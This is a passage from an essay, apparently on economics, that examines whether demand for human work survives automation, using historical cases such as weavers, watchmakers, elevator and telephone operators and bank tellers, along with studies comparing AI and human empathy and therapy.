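But the 1900 figure includes teachers, and the recent ones probably leave most of them out. If slightly more than half of the people in the 1900 figure were mainly teachers, the number of performers per head has not fallen. That is possible, since 57% of the people in that figure were women, many of whom probably taught the piano at home. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Report on Occupations* states that the 1900 census counted people under the occupation that earned them the most money, so farmers who played at weekend dances were not counted as musicians.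 According to the Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930*, many counts from before 1910 are "at best, only roughly comparable" even with those of the next two decades.

So the number of performers per person may have halved or hardly changed. Americans' incomes have risen several times over since 1900, so neither result would fit well with the idea that people hire more human performers as they get richer.

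In the same comments, another reader concluded that live music must be an inferior good, something people buy less of as their incomes rise. The reply was that richer people have bought more live music than poorer people at every point, but new technology reduced everyone's demand. Horses were likewise a normal good in 1880 and still are, although there are far fewer of them.

That reply is correct about the economics but gives little support to Ozimek's optimism. If recordings could cancel the effect of a century of rising incomes, AI might do the same to other human services.

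Many musicians today also play outside bars and ticketed concerts. CollegeGrad's *Musicians and Singers* reports that about 43% work for religious, civic and similar organizations, and only 9% for employers in the performing arts and sports. Data USA's *Musicians and singers* also lists religious organizations as the largest employer. Demand from churches may be very durable, but it depends on attendance as well as on how rich people are.

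### Larger crowds without many more jobs

The largest concerts are more popular than ever. Live Nation, the world's biggest live entertainment company, drew 159 million fans to 55,000 shows in 2025 and had revenue of $25.2 billion (Live Nation, 2026). Lind (2026) reported in *Driven By Global Growth, Live Nation Posts $10.1B In Q3 Revenue* that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.1 billion, 19% more than a year earlier. The company expects nearly 180 million fans in 2026.

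Live Nation's chief executive, Michael Rapino, attributes the company's growth to the appeal of being there in a world of "AI-generated everything". *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) similarly argues that the price of attending in person has risen as machine-made output has become nearly free. Neither has evidence that AI caused the growth. Live Nation has also been buying and building venues, and much of its new audience is outside the United States, where it has been expanding. Not all prices have risen either. Its concert revenue per fan grew by about 4% in 2025, but its cheapest US tickets cost the same as in 2024.

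The crowds have not brought many more jobs for musicians. The official count of US jobs for musicians and singers fell by 9% between 2018 and 2024, a period that includes the pandemic, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects only 1,800 more by 2034. A band can play to 50,000 people with the same number of members it needs to play to 50, and the average Live Nation show has an audience of nearly 2,900.

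Chess and live music are good evidence that an audience can survive, and even grow, after a better or cheaper machine arrives, but they give little reason to think such audiences could employ most people. Ozimek's figure of 200,000 musicians and composers is about one in 800 American workers. Even if demand for them grew tenfold and their numbers grew in proportion, they would make up little more than 1% of the workforce.

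## What happened to handicraft after mechanization

Handicraft is a harder test than chess or concerts of whether buyers will keep paying for human work, because audiences come to see the players, while people who buy a shirt or a chair rarely meet its maker. The test has also run longer, because machines began to transform clothmaking in the 1770s.

### The handloom weavers

Machines at first made British weavers better off, because spinning was mechanized before weaving. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that turning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. Weavers still had to turn this cheap yarn into cloth, working at home on handlooms. In their best years, from about 1780 to 1800, they may have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. The trade was easy to learn and cheap to start,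 so thousands of people joined it, including many former spinners.

Then factories began to use power looms. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home.

| | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay | Weavers in factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20 shillings | Few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8 shillings 3 pence | 11,000 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 6 shillings 3 pence | 56,000 |

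Between 1806 and 1820, handloom weavers' weekly pay fell by 59% while their number rose by 30%. Adjusted for inflation with an index by the economic historian Robert Allen, their pay more than halved. The jobs disappeared later, as the number of weavers fell from 188,000 in 1835 to 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. The trade lasted about fifty years after power-loom factories began to hire, and for most of that time it paid very badly.

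These figures are approximate. Weavers were paid by the piece, so incomes varied a lot, and those who petitioned Parliament had a reason to exaggerate their poverty. But the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* also reports that weekly pay fell from as much as 23 shillings around 1800 to between 5 and 8 shillings in 1826.

The timing of the collapse in handloom weavers' earnings suggests that the power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame, was not the only cause. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, against more than 200,000 handloom weavers. Near the Lancashire town of Colne, a weaving family's earnings fell from 52 shillings a week in 1814 to less than 27 in 1816. A few thousand machines can hardly have caused that alone. The slump after the Napoleonic Wars and the steady arrival of new weavers probably caused much of the early decline.

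Craft workers could again face too much competition from each other. A May 2026 column in The Irish Times warns that if a small group keeps most of the gains from AI, many people could end up competing to please it with labor-intensive work. If the work is easy to learn, as weaving was, their pay could fall even though no machine can satisfy the customers.

Many weavers stayed in handloom weaving because they had no better work. The historian David Landes thought they also valued their independence too much to accept factory discipline, but in 1820 the factories had only 11,000 weaving jobs. A family with a loom at home could keep working however little it paid.

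A large craft workforce can be a sign of poverty rather than of demand for handmade things. India has far more handloom workers than Britain ever had, but its labor is cheap and its law reserves some fabrics for handlooms. Its handloom census counted about 3.5 million weavers and related workers in 2019–20, down from about 6.5 million in 1995.

Most buyers of British cotton cloth seem not to have cared who wove it. Handloom weavers therefore could not charge extra for weaving by hand, and the price of factory cloth limited their earnings. Their history shows what happens to human work when buyers don't value it for being done by a person. The later craft revivals are a better test of whether people will pay for human work, because their customers chose the craft version when a cheaper one was available.

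### The Arts and Crafts movement

In the second half of the nineteenth century, some British designers tried to revive handicraft. The best known was William Morris, whose firm, founded in 1861, sold furniture, textiles, stained glass and wallpaper. Morris was a socialist who thought factory work made workers miserable and their products ugly. He wanted ordinary people to make beautiful things by hand and to own them, and said in a lecture that he did not want "art for a few".

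Morris's customers were mostly wealthy. While decorating an industrialist's country house, he complained of spending his life "ministering to the swinish luxury of the rich", according to the architect W. R. Lethaby.

Part of the difficulty was the time handwork takes. If a chair takes 40 hours to make and the maker earns as much per hour as the buyer, the buyer has to work at least 40 hours to pay for it. The maker can lower the price by accepting less pay, as the weavers did, or by using machines to save time. Morris wanted craftsmen to live well and to enjoy slow, careful work, so neither solution suited him.

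Another designer, C. R. Ashbee, founded the Guild of Handicraft in East London in 1888 and moved it to the Cotswold countryside in 1902, where it closed within six years. The London store Liberty was selling silver and jewelry in a similar style, made largely by machine, at lower prices. In the United States, Gustav Stickley used woodworking machinery to get plain oak furniture into more middle-class homes. Handwork remained expensive and rare even as the style spread.

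### Mechanical watches after quartz

Swiss watchmakers had more success with an outdated technology, the mechanical watch, which runs on a spring and gears. In 1969 the Japanese company Seiko sold the first quartz watch, which keeps time with a battery and a vibrating crystal. Quartz watches soon became cheaper and more accurate than mechanical ones, and by the early 1980s many observers thought the Swiss industry was finished.

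| | Before the crisis | Near the low point | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss mechanical watches exported per year | 40 million (1973) | 3 million (1983) | 5.4 million (2024) |
| Swiss share of world watch exports, by value | 55% | About 30% | 55% (2008) |
| Jobs in the Swiss watch industry | 89,000 (1970) | 33,000 (1985) | 64,807 (2025) |

The first two export figures come from FEE, an American free-market think tank. The last comes from *Swiss watch exports* (2025), the official statistics published by FH, the Swiss watchmakers' federation. The shares of world exports come from Raffaelli's *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (2013). The earlier job numbers come from Donzé's *The Comeback of the Swiss Watch Industry on the World Market* (2011), and the latest from Swissinfo's *Swiss watch industry records first job decline since Covid*.

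The Swiss watch industry recovered by selling fewer watches at much higher prices. In 2024, mechanical watches made up 35% of the watches Switzerland exported but 86% of their value. The average export price was about 3,950 Swiss francs for a mechanical watch, compared with 360 for an electronic one. The shift continued between 2018 and 2024, when the number of mechanical watches exported fell by 29% while their total value rose by 30%.

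People who spend thousands of francs on a watch that is less accurate than a phone must want something other than the time, such as status, tradition or fine mechanics to admire. This is good evidence that a product can survive, and earn more than before, after a machine does its practical job better.

The comeback of Swiss watchmaking is weaker evidence about handwork, because a mechanical watch need not be handmade. Donzé studied the Swatch Group, which formed when the two largest Swiss watch companies merged in 1983 and became the world's biggest watchmaker. The group moved production of movements, the working parts inside a watch, into one subsidiary, cut the number of models and automated the work. Omega, Longines and Rado stopped making their own movements between 1984 and 1987 and focused on selling watches. The group also opened plants in Asia. Donzé credits the comeback mainly to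 this reorganization and to new marketing, and less to the cheap plastic quartz Swatch.

Some mechanical watches now involve very little handwork. Machines automatically assemble the movement of Swatch's Sistem51, launched in 2013. According to FH's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026* (2026), exports of mechanical watches priced below 500 francs rose by 23.8% and accounted for most of the growth in the number of watches sold. At the other extreme, a few independent watchmakers finish nearly every part by hand and produce only a few dozen watches a year, but the export figures for mechanical watches combine both kinds.

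Jobs have recovered less than sales. The Swiss watch industry employs nearly twice as many people as in 1985, but 27% fewer than in 1970, and many of its employees make quartz watches or work in offices. It employs little more than 1% of all workers in Switzerland, although it sells worldwide. Demand also depends on a few markets. FH's *Swiss watch exports in 2025* (2026) reports that exports to China fell by more than a third in two years.

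### Craft beer and the meaning of "craft"

Mechanical watches appeal mainly to the rich, but craft beer has reached ordinary buyers. By the 1970s a few large companies dominated American brewing, and thousands of small breweries have opened since then. Craft brewers sold about 13% of the beer in the United States in 2024 and took in about a quarter of the money, according to their trade group, the Brewers Association. Drinkers paid roughly twice as much per glass for craft beer as for other beer, partly because of where they drank it.

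Craft brewing also created jobs. Between 2008 and 2016, employment in American breweries more than doubled, even though Americans were drinking less beer. Small breweries need more workers per barrel, and customers were willing to pay for the extra labor. Imas's argument predicts this pattern, which appears here in a product almost anyone can afford.

But "craft" in this market describes a company's size and ownership. A brewer can produce up to six million barrels a year, enough to fill almost two billion 12-ounce bottles, and still count as craft. Even in much smaller breweries, pumps, steel tanks and canning lines do most of the physical work. The Brewers Association counts nearly 200,000 jobs at craft brewers, but that includes people serving food and drink in brewpubs and taprooms. Many drinkers may be paying for a flavor they like and a local place to meet, and very little for handwork.

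No official statistics show how much of either product people make by hand. The shares below are therefore upper limits for the handmade part, except in the case of cotton:

| Product | Share of quantity | Share of sales value | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwoven cotton, Britain, 1862 | Very small | Very small | 3,000 of 455,000 cotton workers (0.7%) |
| Mechanical watches, Swiss exports, 2024 | 35% | 86% | Some of about 65,000 |
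| Craft beer, United States, 2024 | About 13% | About 25% | Nearly 200,000, including serving staff |

The 86% also leaves out watches from other countries, so the share of the world market would be much lower. Handwoven cotton has never made a comparable comeback in Britain. The best-known handwoven British cloth today is Harris Tweed, a wool cloth woven by at most a few hundred islanders in their homes in the Outer Hebrides.

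### Two readings of the decline

Imas argues that the disappearance of so many artisans doesn't show that people care little for human work. A factory shirt met the basic need for clothing at a fraction of the old price, and most households were too poor to pay more for a handmade one. In this view, buyers will return to human work once they are rich enough.

The opposing reading is that the next stage should have arrived long ago. The average income in Britain is more than ten times what it was in the 1820s, and most households could afford some handwoven clothes or a handmade table. They mostly buy factory versions and spend the rest of their money on cars, holidays, phones and other things, many of which did not exist in the 1820s. Trammell's argument about new goods would explain why.

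However, growth has been a weaker test of Imas's reading than these incomes suggest. Because of cost disease, a shirt that takes 20 hours to make by hand costs a buyer who earns the same wage as its maker 20 hours' pay in any century. Suppose a household once earned 60 hours' pay a week and spent 54 of them on food, rent and other necessities. The shirt would have cost more than three weeks of its spare income. For a modern household that earns 40 hours' pay and spends 20 on necessities, it costs one week of spare income. In this example, handwork has become about three times easier to afford, however much richer the household has become in other ways.

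If AI made necessities almost free, a household that still had an income could spend nearly all of the 40 hours' pay on other things. That would make handwork only about twice as affordable as today. Imas's argument therefore depends on people's tastes changing considerably as they get richer, because cheaper necessities alone would not bring back mass craft employment.

Buyers have sometimes returned to older or more labor-intensive products, as they did with watches and beer, but only to particular ones, and the producers have used machines wherever customers didn't object. For manufactured objects, the second reading fits the record better. Imas doesn't say how rich people must be before they return to handmade things, so almost any delay is consistent with the theory. This evidence matters less for the relational sector as a whole, because most of the jobs Imas has in mind are services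 such as teaching and nursing.

### Evidence that could separate them

Researchers could compare lottery winners with people who bought losing tickets. If tight budgets keep people from buying handmade furniture and clothes, winners should spend a larger share of their money on them. If they buy bigger houses and more travel instead, budgets are not the main obstacle. The study would need to record the hours of handwork that went into each purchase, because labels such as "craft" are a poor guide to how much was done by hand.

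Lottery winners can choose only among goods that already exist, so their purchases would not settle the dispute about new ones. To settle it, researchers would have to compare households with the same purchasing power in different decades, such as 1985 and 2025, and adjust for the rising relative price of handwork. If the later households spent a smaller share on handmade things, new products would be the likely reason, as Trammell expects. If they spent the same share or more, and the share kept growing as households became richer, Imas would have much better evidence that the decline of crafts was temporary.

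## Elevators, switchboards and bank counters: where the human operator went

Service jobs that machines have taken over are a closer test of Imas's argument than handicraft. Elevator operators, telephone operators and bank tellers dealt with the public every day, and machines could do the central task of each job long before most of the workers left.

### Elevators without operators

Push-button elevators ran in private homes and small apartment buildings from the 1890s, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. The historian Lee Gray told Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, that people would walk into a driverless elevator, walk straight back out and look for someone to ask where the operator was. Henn dates the driverless elevator to 1900 and says the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with it.

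Fear explains only part of that delay. The first push-button systems suited buildings with light traffic but could not cope with crowds. In 1925, engineers at the manufacturer Otis filed patents for a group of elevators that could share out calls without an operator, but their other designs from that year still relied on one. Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's claim that a later system, in an insurance building in Evanston, Illinois, made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time. It cost 2.5% more to install than elevators with operators. For a building where those would cost $200,000, the owner would pay an extra $5,000 once and then save several people's wages every year.

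A 1945 strike by New York's elevator operators had given owners another reason to want such a system. The strike kept 1.5 million office workers from getting to work and cost the city $100 million in taxes, according to Henn. To calm riders, manufacturers then ran advertisements that showed children pressing the buttons and grandmothers riding safely. The elevators also had a red stop button and a telephone for emergencies.

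Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes a recorded voice that Westinghouse introduced in a New York office building in 1954, which asked passengers to press a button for their floor. The New Yorker reported that year that owners were keeping operators in automatic elevators, which did not need them, until tenants were brave enough to ride without them.

Once elevators could handle office crowds, most of the operators' jobs disappeared in little more than a decade. New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, by a union president's count in Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The economist James Bessen later checked what had become of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census and found that automation had eliminated only elevator operator, according to Quartz's *automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation*.

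In 1963 some young women in New York refused to board an empty elevator and waited until about half a dozen people were inside. They were probably afraid of being alone with a stranger rather than of the machine, so getting used to the buttons would not have helped. An operator would have protected them, but riders had no way to pay for one themselves because the building's owner made the decision. Very few landlords kept operators and charged more rent, which suggests that most tenants did not value operators enough to pay the difference.

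### Telephone operators

Telephone companies wanted operators who had a pleasing voice and did not easily lose their temper with irritable customers. Operators helped callers who did not know how to reach someone and built relationships with customers. About 2% of working women in the United States did this job in 1920 (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024, *Answering the Call of Automation*).

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented the automatic telephone exchange in 1889 so that calls could be connected without an operator. He allegedly did so because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls.

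AT&T, which ran most of the American network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute most of this delay to the company's own organization and costs. Connecting calls was bound up with billing, directories and telephone numbers, so AT&T had to change all of them together. Dial equipment also saved money mainly in large markets, because the work of connecting calls by hand grew much faster than the number of subscribers. A network with $n$ subscribers has $n(n-1)/2$ possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers, while small towns could manage with a few operators.

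Some customers were upset at having to dial their own calls. AT&T used newspaper announcements, film previews and demonstrations to teach them how, and made allowances for people who refused. Some customers may have hired secretaries to place their calls, which would have kept a person doing the work at the customer's expense.

When one of the smaller cities switched to dial, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators fell by 50 to 80%. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow existing operators from one census to the next. They compared operators in cities that switched with those in cities that did not, and with similar working women in the same neighborhoods.

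Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be doing the same work, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. The women who kept working were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation.

Younger women who entered the job market after the switch were as likely to find work as those who had entered before it. More of them became secretaries, typists or food service workers. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for the workers who had become available. These results are encouraging for ordinary automation, but much less so for full automation. In the 1930s, employers needed people to type letters and carry plates because no machine could do those things as cheaply.

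Employment in an occupation can grow long after customers have stopped needing a person for its main task. Census Bureau figures show 249,000 telephone operators nationally in 1930, 214,000 in 1940 and 420,000 in 1970. By then the network had grown enormously, and people still handled long-distance calls and requests for information. Machines later took over most of that work too.

### Bank tellers

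Economists often cite bank tellers as workers who survived the machine that was supposed to replace them. American banks began installing cash machines around 1970 but went on hiring tellers for decades. Bessen argues that this happened because cash machines made branches cheaper to run. Between 1988 and 2004, the average city branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, but the number of city branches rose 43%. By these figures, the total number of tellers in city branches fell only about 7%. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling the bank's other services, where a relationship with the customer helped.

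However, teller jobs were already growing before cash machines spread. The Census Bureau counted 135,000 tellers in 1960 and 253,000 in 1970, when the machines had barely arrived. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1982) then found that tellers were among the fastest-growing occupations between 1972 and 1980, growing by at least 75%. Demand for banking was already rising quickly and would probably have created many of these jobs without the machines.

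Online banking had a different effect because it replaced visits to the branch. A customer who withdrew cash from a machine might still go inside to ask about a loan, but one who paid bills and deposited checks by phone had little reason to come at all. Banks closed branches, partly because of mergers, and the number of tellers fell from about 550,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in the early 2020s.

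Many customers may have enjoyed talking to a teller, but few kept visiting the bank just for the conversation. Tellers, like the cinema musicians, depended on customers who had come for something else.

### Waiters, cashiers, travel agents and baristas

In the essay for EIG, Ozimek counts 1.9 million waiters, 3.2 million cashiers and 67,500 travel agents in the United States, although customers have for years been able to order from a tablet, scan their own groceries and book their own flights.

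Restaurants would need most of their waiters even if no diner cared about being served by a person, so waiters are weaker evidence than they seem that the human touch protects jobs. The restaurant chain Chili's introduced ordering tablets at 125 locations in 2013, and thousands of restaurants now have them, yet official forecasters expect the number of waiters to fall by only 1% over a decade. Ozimek concludes that the job has been fully automated "on paper", but a tablet can't carry plates or clear a table. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that a robot waiter would have to do all of this in time with the kitchen and the customers.

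The choices restaurants make freely are more informative. At Olive Garden, customers can order and pay by tablet, but a waiter still greets them, offers to take the order and checks on them during the meal. Expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets and often have more staff per table. Ozimek once visited one that employed two men just to open the door and greet customers by name. Guests could have opened the door themselves, as elevator passengers could have pressed their own buttons, but at the restaurant the attention was part of the luxury they were paying for.

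The cashier figure is weak evidence that customers value the human touch. A self-checkout machine leaves the scanning and packing to the customer, so someone with a full cart may prefer a cashier just to avoid the work. Travel agents have fared worse than Ozimek's figure suggests, since there were nearly twice as many in 2000. Many of those who remain arrange complicated trips or help when something goes wrong. Their customers may value expertise more than human contact, and an AI agent could also offer expertise.

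Starbucks is a rarer case of a company changing direction after trying automation. Imas reports that the company spent several years automating coffee-making and running stores with fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that better seats, ceramic cups and handwritten notes on cups had encouraged customers to stay.

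That fits Imas's theory, but two of Niccol's three examples are furniture and crockery. More baristas can also shorten the line, which would please customers who never speak to them. To measure the value of human contact, Starbucks would have to compare stores with the same seats, prices and waiting times but different numbers of visible staff. The reversal suggests that the earlier automation made the stores worse. It is weaker evidence that customers will always want a human barista.

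### When people prefer no human

A person can also make a service less attractive. In 1954, a New Yorker reporter preferred a talking elevator to a human operator because the machine would never stop to tell a joke or sell sweepstakes tickets. In such cases the human premium is negative, meaning customers would pay to avoid the person.

Driverless taxis may be a modern example. In spring 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found that the average ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 with Waymo, Google's sister company, compared with $15.58 with Uber and $14.44 with Lyft. Many people paid more for Waymo even though they could have ordered a human driver. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

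The difference in price overstates how much riders would pay to be alone. Nobody has to tip a Waymo, and a 20% tip would bring the Uber fare to about $18.70, closing nearly two thirds of the gap. Some riders were paying for the novelty, a newer car or a smoother ride. Others probably wanted privacy, or felt safer without a stranger at the wheel. These riders were not willing to pay extra for a human driver, and most taxi passengers have never wanted much from a driver beyond getting to their destination.

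Waymo's *examples of automation that raised eyebrows before becoming mainstream* compares people's reluctance to use its cars with the early fear of driverless elevators. The company has an interest in that comparison, but it seems reasonable for riders who worry only about safety, because that worry should fade if the cars keep arriving without accidents. An elderly passenger who needs help getting to the front door would still be reluctant, unless Waymo found another way to provide that help.

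### Telling a lasting preference from a passing one

These cases suggest a way to judge whether a service job will survive better machines. The test is whether customers would still pay more for a person after years of using a machine that did the whole job well.

| Job | What customers mainly wanted | Why some wanted a person | Who made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator operator | To reach their floor | Fear of the machine, or of strangers | Building owners |
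| Telephone operator | To reach someone else | Habit, and help with difficult calls | Telephone companies |
| Bank teller | To deposit, withdraw or pay money | Advice and reassurance | Customers stopped visiting, then banks closed branches |
| Waiter in an expensive restaurant | A pleasant evening | Personal attention is part of the evening | Diners, by choosing where to eat |
| Taxi driver | To reach an address | Distrust of the machine, or need for help | Riders, where both kinds are available |

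If customers want only the result, as elevator passengers did, a good enough machine can replace the person who provides it. Restaurant greeters are different because guests are paying for a welcome, which an automatic door does not provide.

A preference based on fear should weaken with experience, so first-time riders' opinions of driverless taxis are poor evidence of what they will want later. Researchers would learn more from people who have taken fifty such rides and can still order a human driver. If many of them go back to human drivers at a higher price, they probably value something the machine does not provide.

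The best evidence of whether people will pay for human work comes from markets where the same customer can choose either the human or the machine version and pay the difference in price. If a company removes its staff and customers have no alternative, they may accept the change only because they don't want to give up the service. Other companies may keep their staff because of a law, a union contract or a task that machines can't yet do.

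Telephone customer service looks much like the old telephone exchange. Callers usually want a refund or a working internet connection, and many ask for a person because the automated system can't provide what they need. The company decides who answers, and customers rarely choose an internet provider for its call center. Most of these jobs therefore seem unlikely to survive AI agents that can solve the same problems. A company could check this by giving its AI the same power to grant refunds as its staff, then counting how many callers who have used the AI before still ask for a human.

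Bartenders have better prospects, at least in some bars. A machine can already pour a drink, and anyone can drink more cheaply at home, so regulars at a neighborhood bar must be paying for something else, often the company. If the owner replaces the bartender with a machine, they can go to another bar. At a stadium counter, most people just want a beer before the game restarts. Even if its regulars still want a bartender, a neighborhood bar might need fewer of them, because each could look after more customers with a machine mixing the drinks.

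## Care, companionship and teaching: whether AI can take the human's place

Teachers, nurses, therapists and childcare workers far outnumber musicians and watchmakers, so the relational sector will be large only if people keep wanting humans in jobs like these. Having a human also seems likely to matter most in these jobs. A frightened patient may want somebody at the bedside much more than a bank customer wants to chat with the teller.

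### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

Susskind distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. Some programs are already better than people at telling real pain in a face from faked pain, but he thinks machines cannot share the pain. That would protect the jobs of psychologists, priests and teachers whenever people want someone to share their feelings as well as understand them.

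But people run short of empathy, especially after long shifts. Kulveit and colleagues, who expect machines to compete with people even as companions, point out that AI workers never tire and can work anywhere. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe a similar argument about empathy. It holds that what matters is whether the person feels cared for, and that AI can offer steady support at any hour to people who have nobody else to ask.

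The two sides disagree about what the recipient wants. A machine that comforts a grieving man gives him what he wants if he wants comfort, but not if he wants somebody to be sad with him. He can't observe anyone else's feelings directly, though, so his comfort depends on what a reply contains and who he thinks sent it, both of which researchers can vary.

### Sympathetic words from a machine

People who don't know the source of a reply tend to prefer the machine's. In one experiment that Wenger and colleagues describe, researchers took medical questions that physicians had answered on a Reddit forum and had an AI answer them too. Medical professionals who did not know the source of each answer preferred the AI's answers in 78.6% of 585 cases and also found them more empathetic.

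*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* separated the effect of an answer's wording from that of its stated author by telling participants the wrong author for some answers. The chatbot's answers averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60, a large gap relative to the standard deviation of about 0.8. Participants also rated answers higher when they thought a physician had written them. The highest ratings went to chatbot answers attributed to physicians.

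Physicians who answer strangers online may not try very hard to be kind, but *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that observers also rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew the source. The same paper describes an experiment with people who had asked for help with a problem of their own. The AI's replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. When both kinds of reply were correctly labeled, the two effects canceled out.

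The label seems to matter most where Susskind's distinction would predict. In nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, people found the same replies more supportive and caring when they thought a person had written them, according to Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), the paper on these experiments, traces the difference mainly to replies that express shared feeling and care. Participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply instead of getting a chatbot's at once, as Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports.

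Wenger and colleagues had participants read about a painful or happy event, or describe one from their own lives, and then choose a reply from a human or an AI. Participants always knew the true source, and afterwards they rated the reply on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | Situations | Human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults | Imagined | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
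| 196 students | Imagined | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Imagined | Crisis responders and other skilled writers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults | Their own | Strangers recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column gives empathy ratings, except in the first study, where it averages several similar ratings. In all four studies, people chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher. They rated replies by skilled human writers nearly as high as the AI's.

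The preference for humans was consistent but mild. Choosing a human cost nothing, yet all but 18 of the 543 people in the first three studies chose the AI at least once. Some of them may just have been curious about it. The preference may also come from a general reluctance to rely on machines, which may have nothing to do with empathy.

Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, which is a problem for Krier's idea that customers will pay for a person's time. Participants felt more cared for when a reply seemed to have taken effort, especially if a human had written it, but the average human reply didn't give that impression.

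All the humans in these experiments were strangers. AI can more easily replace a short message from a stranger than the same message from a sister, or from a nurse who has looked after someone for a year.

### Whether patients get better

Therapy patients want to recover more than they want kind words. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) tested whether patients' recovery depends on who helps them. In the Swedish trial, 220 adults with social anxiety took a nine-week online course in cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question anxious thoughts and gradually face what they fear. Another 43 stayed on a waiting list.

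Of those who took the course, 176 also received written feedback about once a week. Human therapists wrote it for half of them and an AI for the other half. The researchers misled roughly half of each group about who had written it.

Average scores on an anxiety scale from 0 to 68 fell from about 40 to the 20s with either kind of feedback. Patients with AI feedback ended the course 1.15 points worse off than those with human feedback, but the margin of error ranged from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI feedback no worse only if they could rule out a gap of more than 3.3 points, and the trial was too small for that. What patients were told about the source of the feedback had no detectable effect on their anxiety or their bond with whoever was helping them.

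Before the course, 49% of patients would have preferred feedback from a human, 13% would have preferred an AI, and nearly all the rest had no preference. After it ended, the researchers offered to tell every patient whether their feedback had really come from a human or an AI, and only about 20% wanted to know. Many patients had stopped answering questionnaires by then, so some may not have asked because they had lost interest in the trial. Even so, 20% is surprisingly low if people care deeply about having a human therapist.

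The trial doesn't show that AI can replace therapists, because the human feedback had no measurable benefit either. The 44 patients who took the course without feedback improved about as much as those who received feedback. Most of the improvement may have come from the course itself, which people had written.

The trial does show how few hours of human work a treatment might need. A psychologist checked every AI message before it was sent and never changed one. Hlynsson and colleagues say that therapists usually spend about 20 minutes a week on each patient's feedback, so a therapist working 40 hours a week could look after 120 patients. If checking an AI's draft took two minutes, the same therapist could look after 1,200. Even if patients insisted on a responsible human, they could need only a tenth as many therapists.

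In another trial, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) told 60 anxious young adults that their therapist was an AI, although half of them were writing to trained student counselors (*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*). Neither group did significantly better than 30 people who got no treatment. But those with a human counselor felt they had benefited more. The label can't explain this difference, since everyone expected an AI. Participants also found the counselors more flexible and supportive. The AI ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so the counselors' advantage may already have disappeared.

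The wider evidence on AI therapy is mixed and often poor:

- Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, describes a review of 20 trials in which generative AI reduced depression by about 0.21 standard deviations and had no significant effect on anxiety. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed patients for more than three months.
- *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a larger effect on depression, 0.40 standard deviations, but almost none on anxiety.
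- In *Anna vs. Judith*, 102 adults with social anxiety used one of two therapies delivered entirely by AI or joined a waiting list. After four weeks neither therapy was significantly better than waiting, though one of them was a month later.
- *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* had the best result for AI. Of the young adults who began with serious anxiety, 56.5% of those using an AI no longer had it at the end, compared with 10.4% of those in group therapy.

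None of these trials compared AI to regular private sessions with an experienced therapist, which is what most people imagine when they say they want a human. They are more informative about cheap forms of help. For someone facing months on a waiting list, the alternative to an AI is often no therapist.

Insurers and public health services pay for much of this treatment, so patients may not get to choose between a human and a machine. As with elevators, whoever pays may choose the machine if the results are about as good. Patients who believe only a human can help them might then refuse treatment or pay for a human therapist themselves.

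### Companions and loneliness

Machines have done less well as company. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 of its first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted another new student they had never met, a second chatted with an AI, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. The AI did no better than the journal, and loneliness fell only among those who texted a person, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

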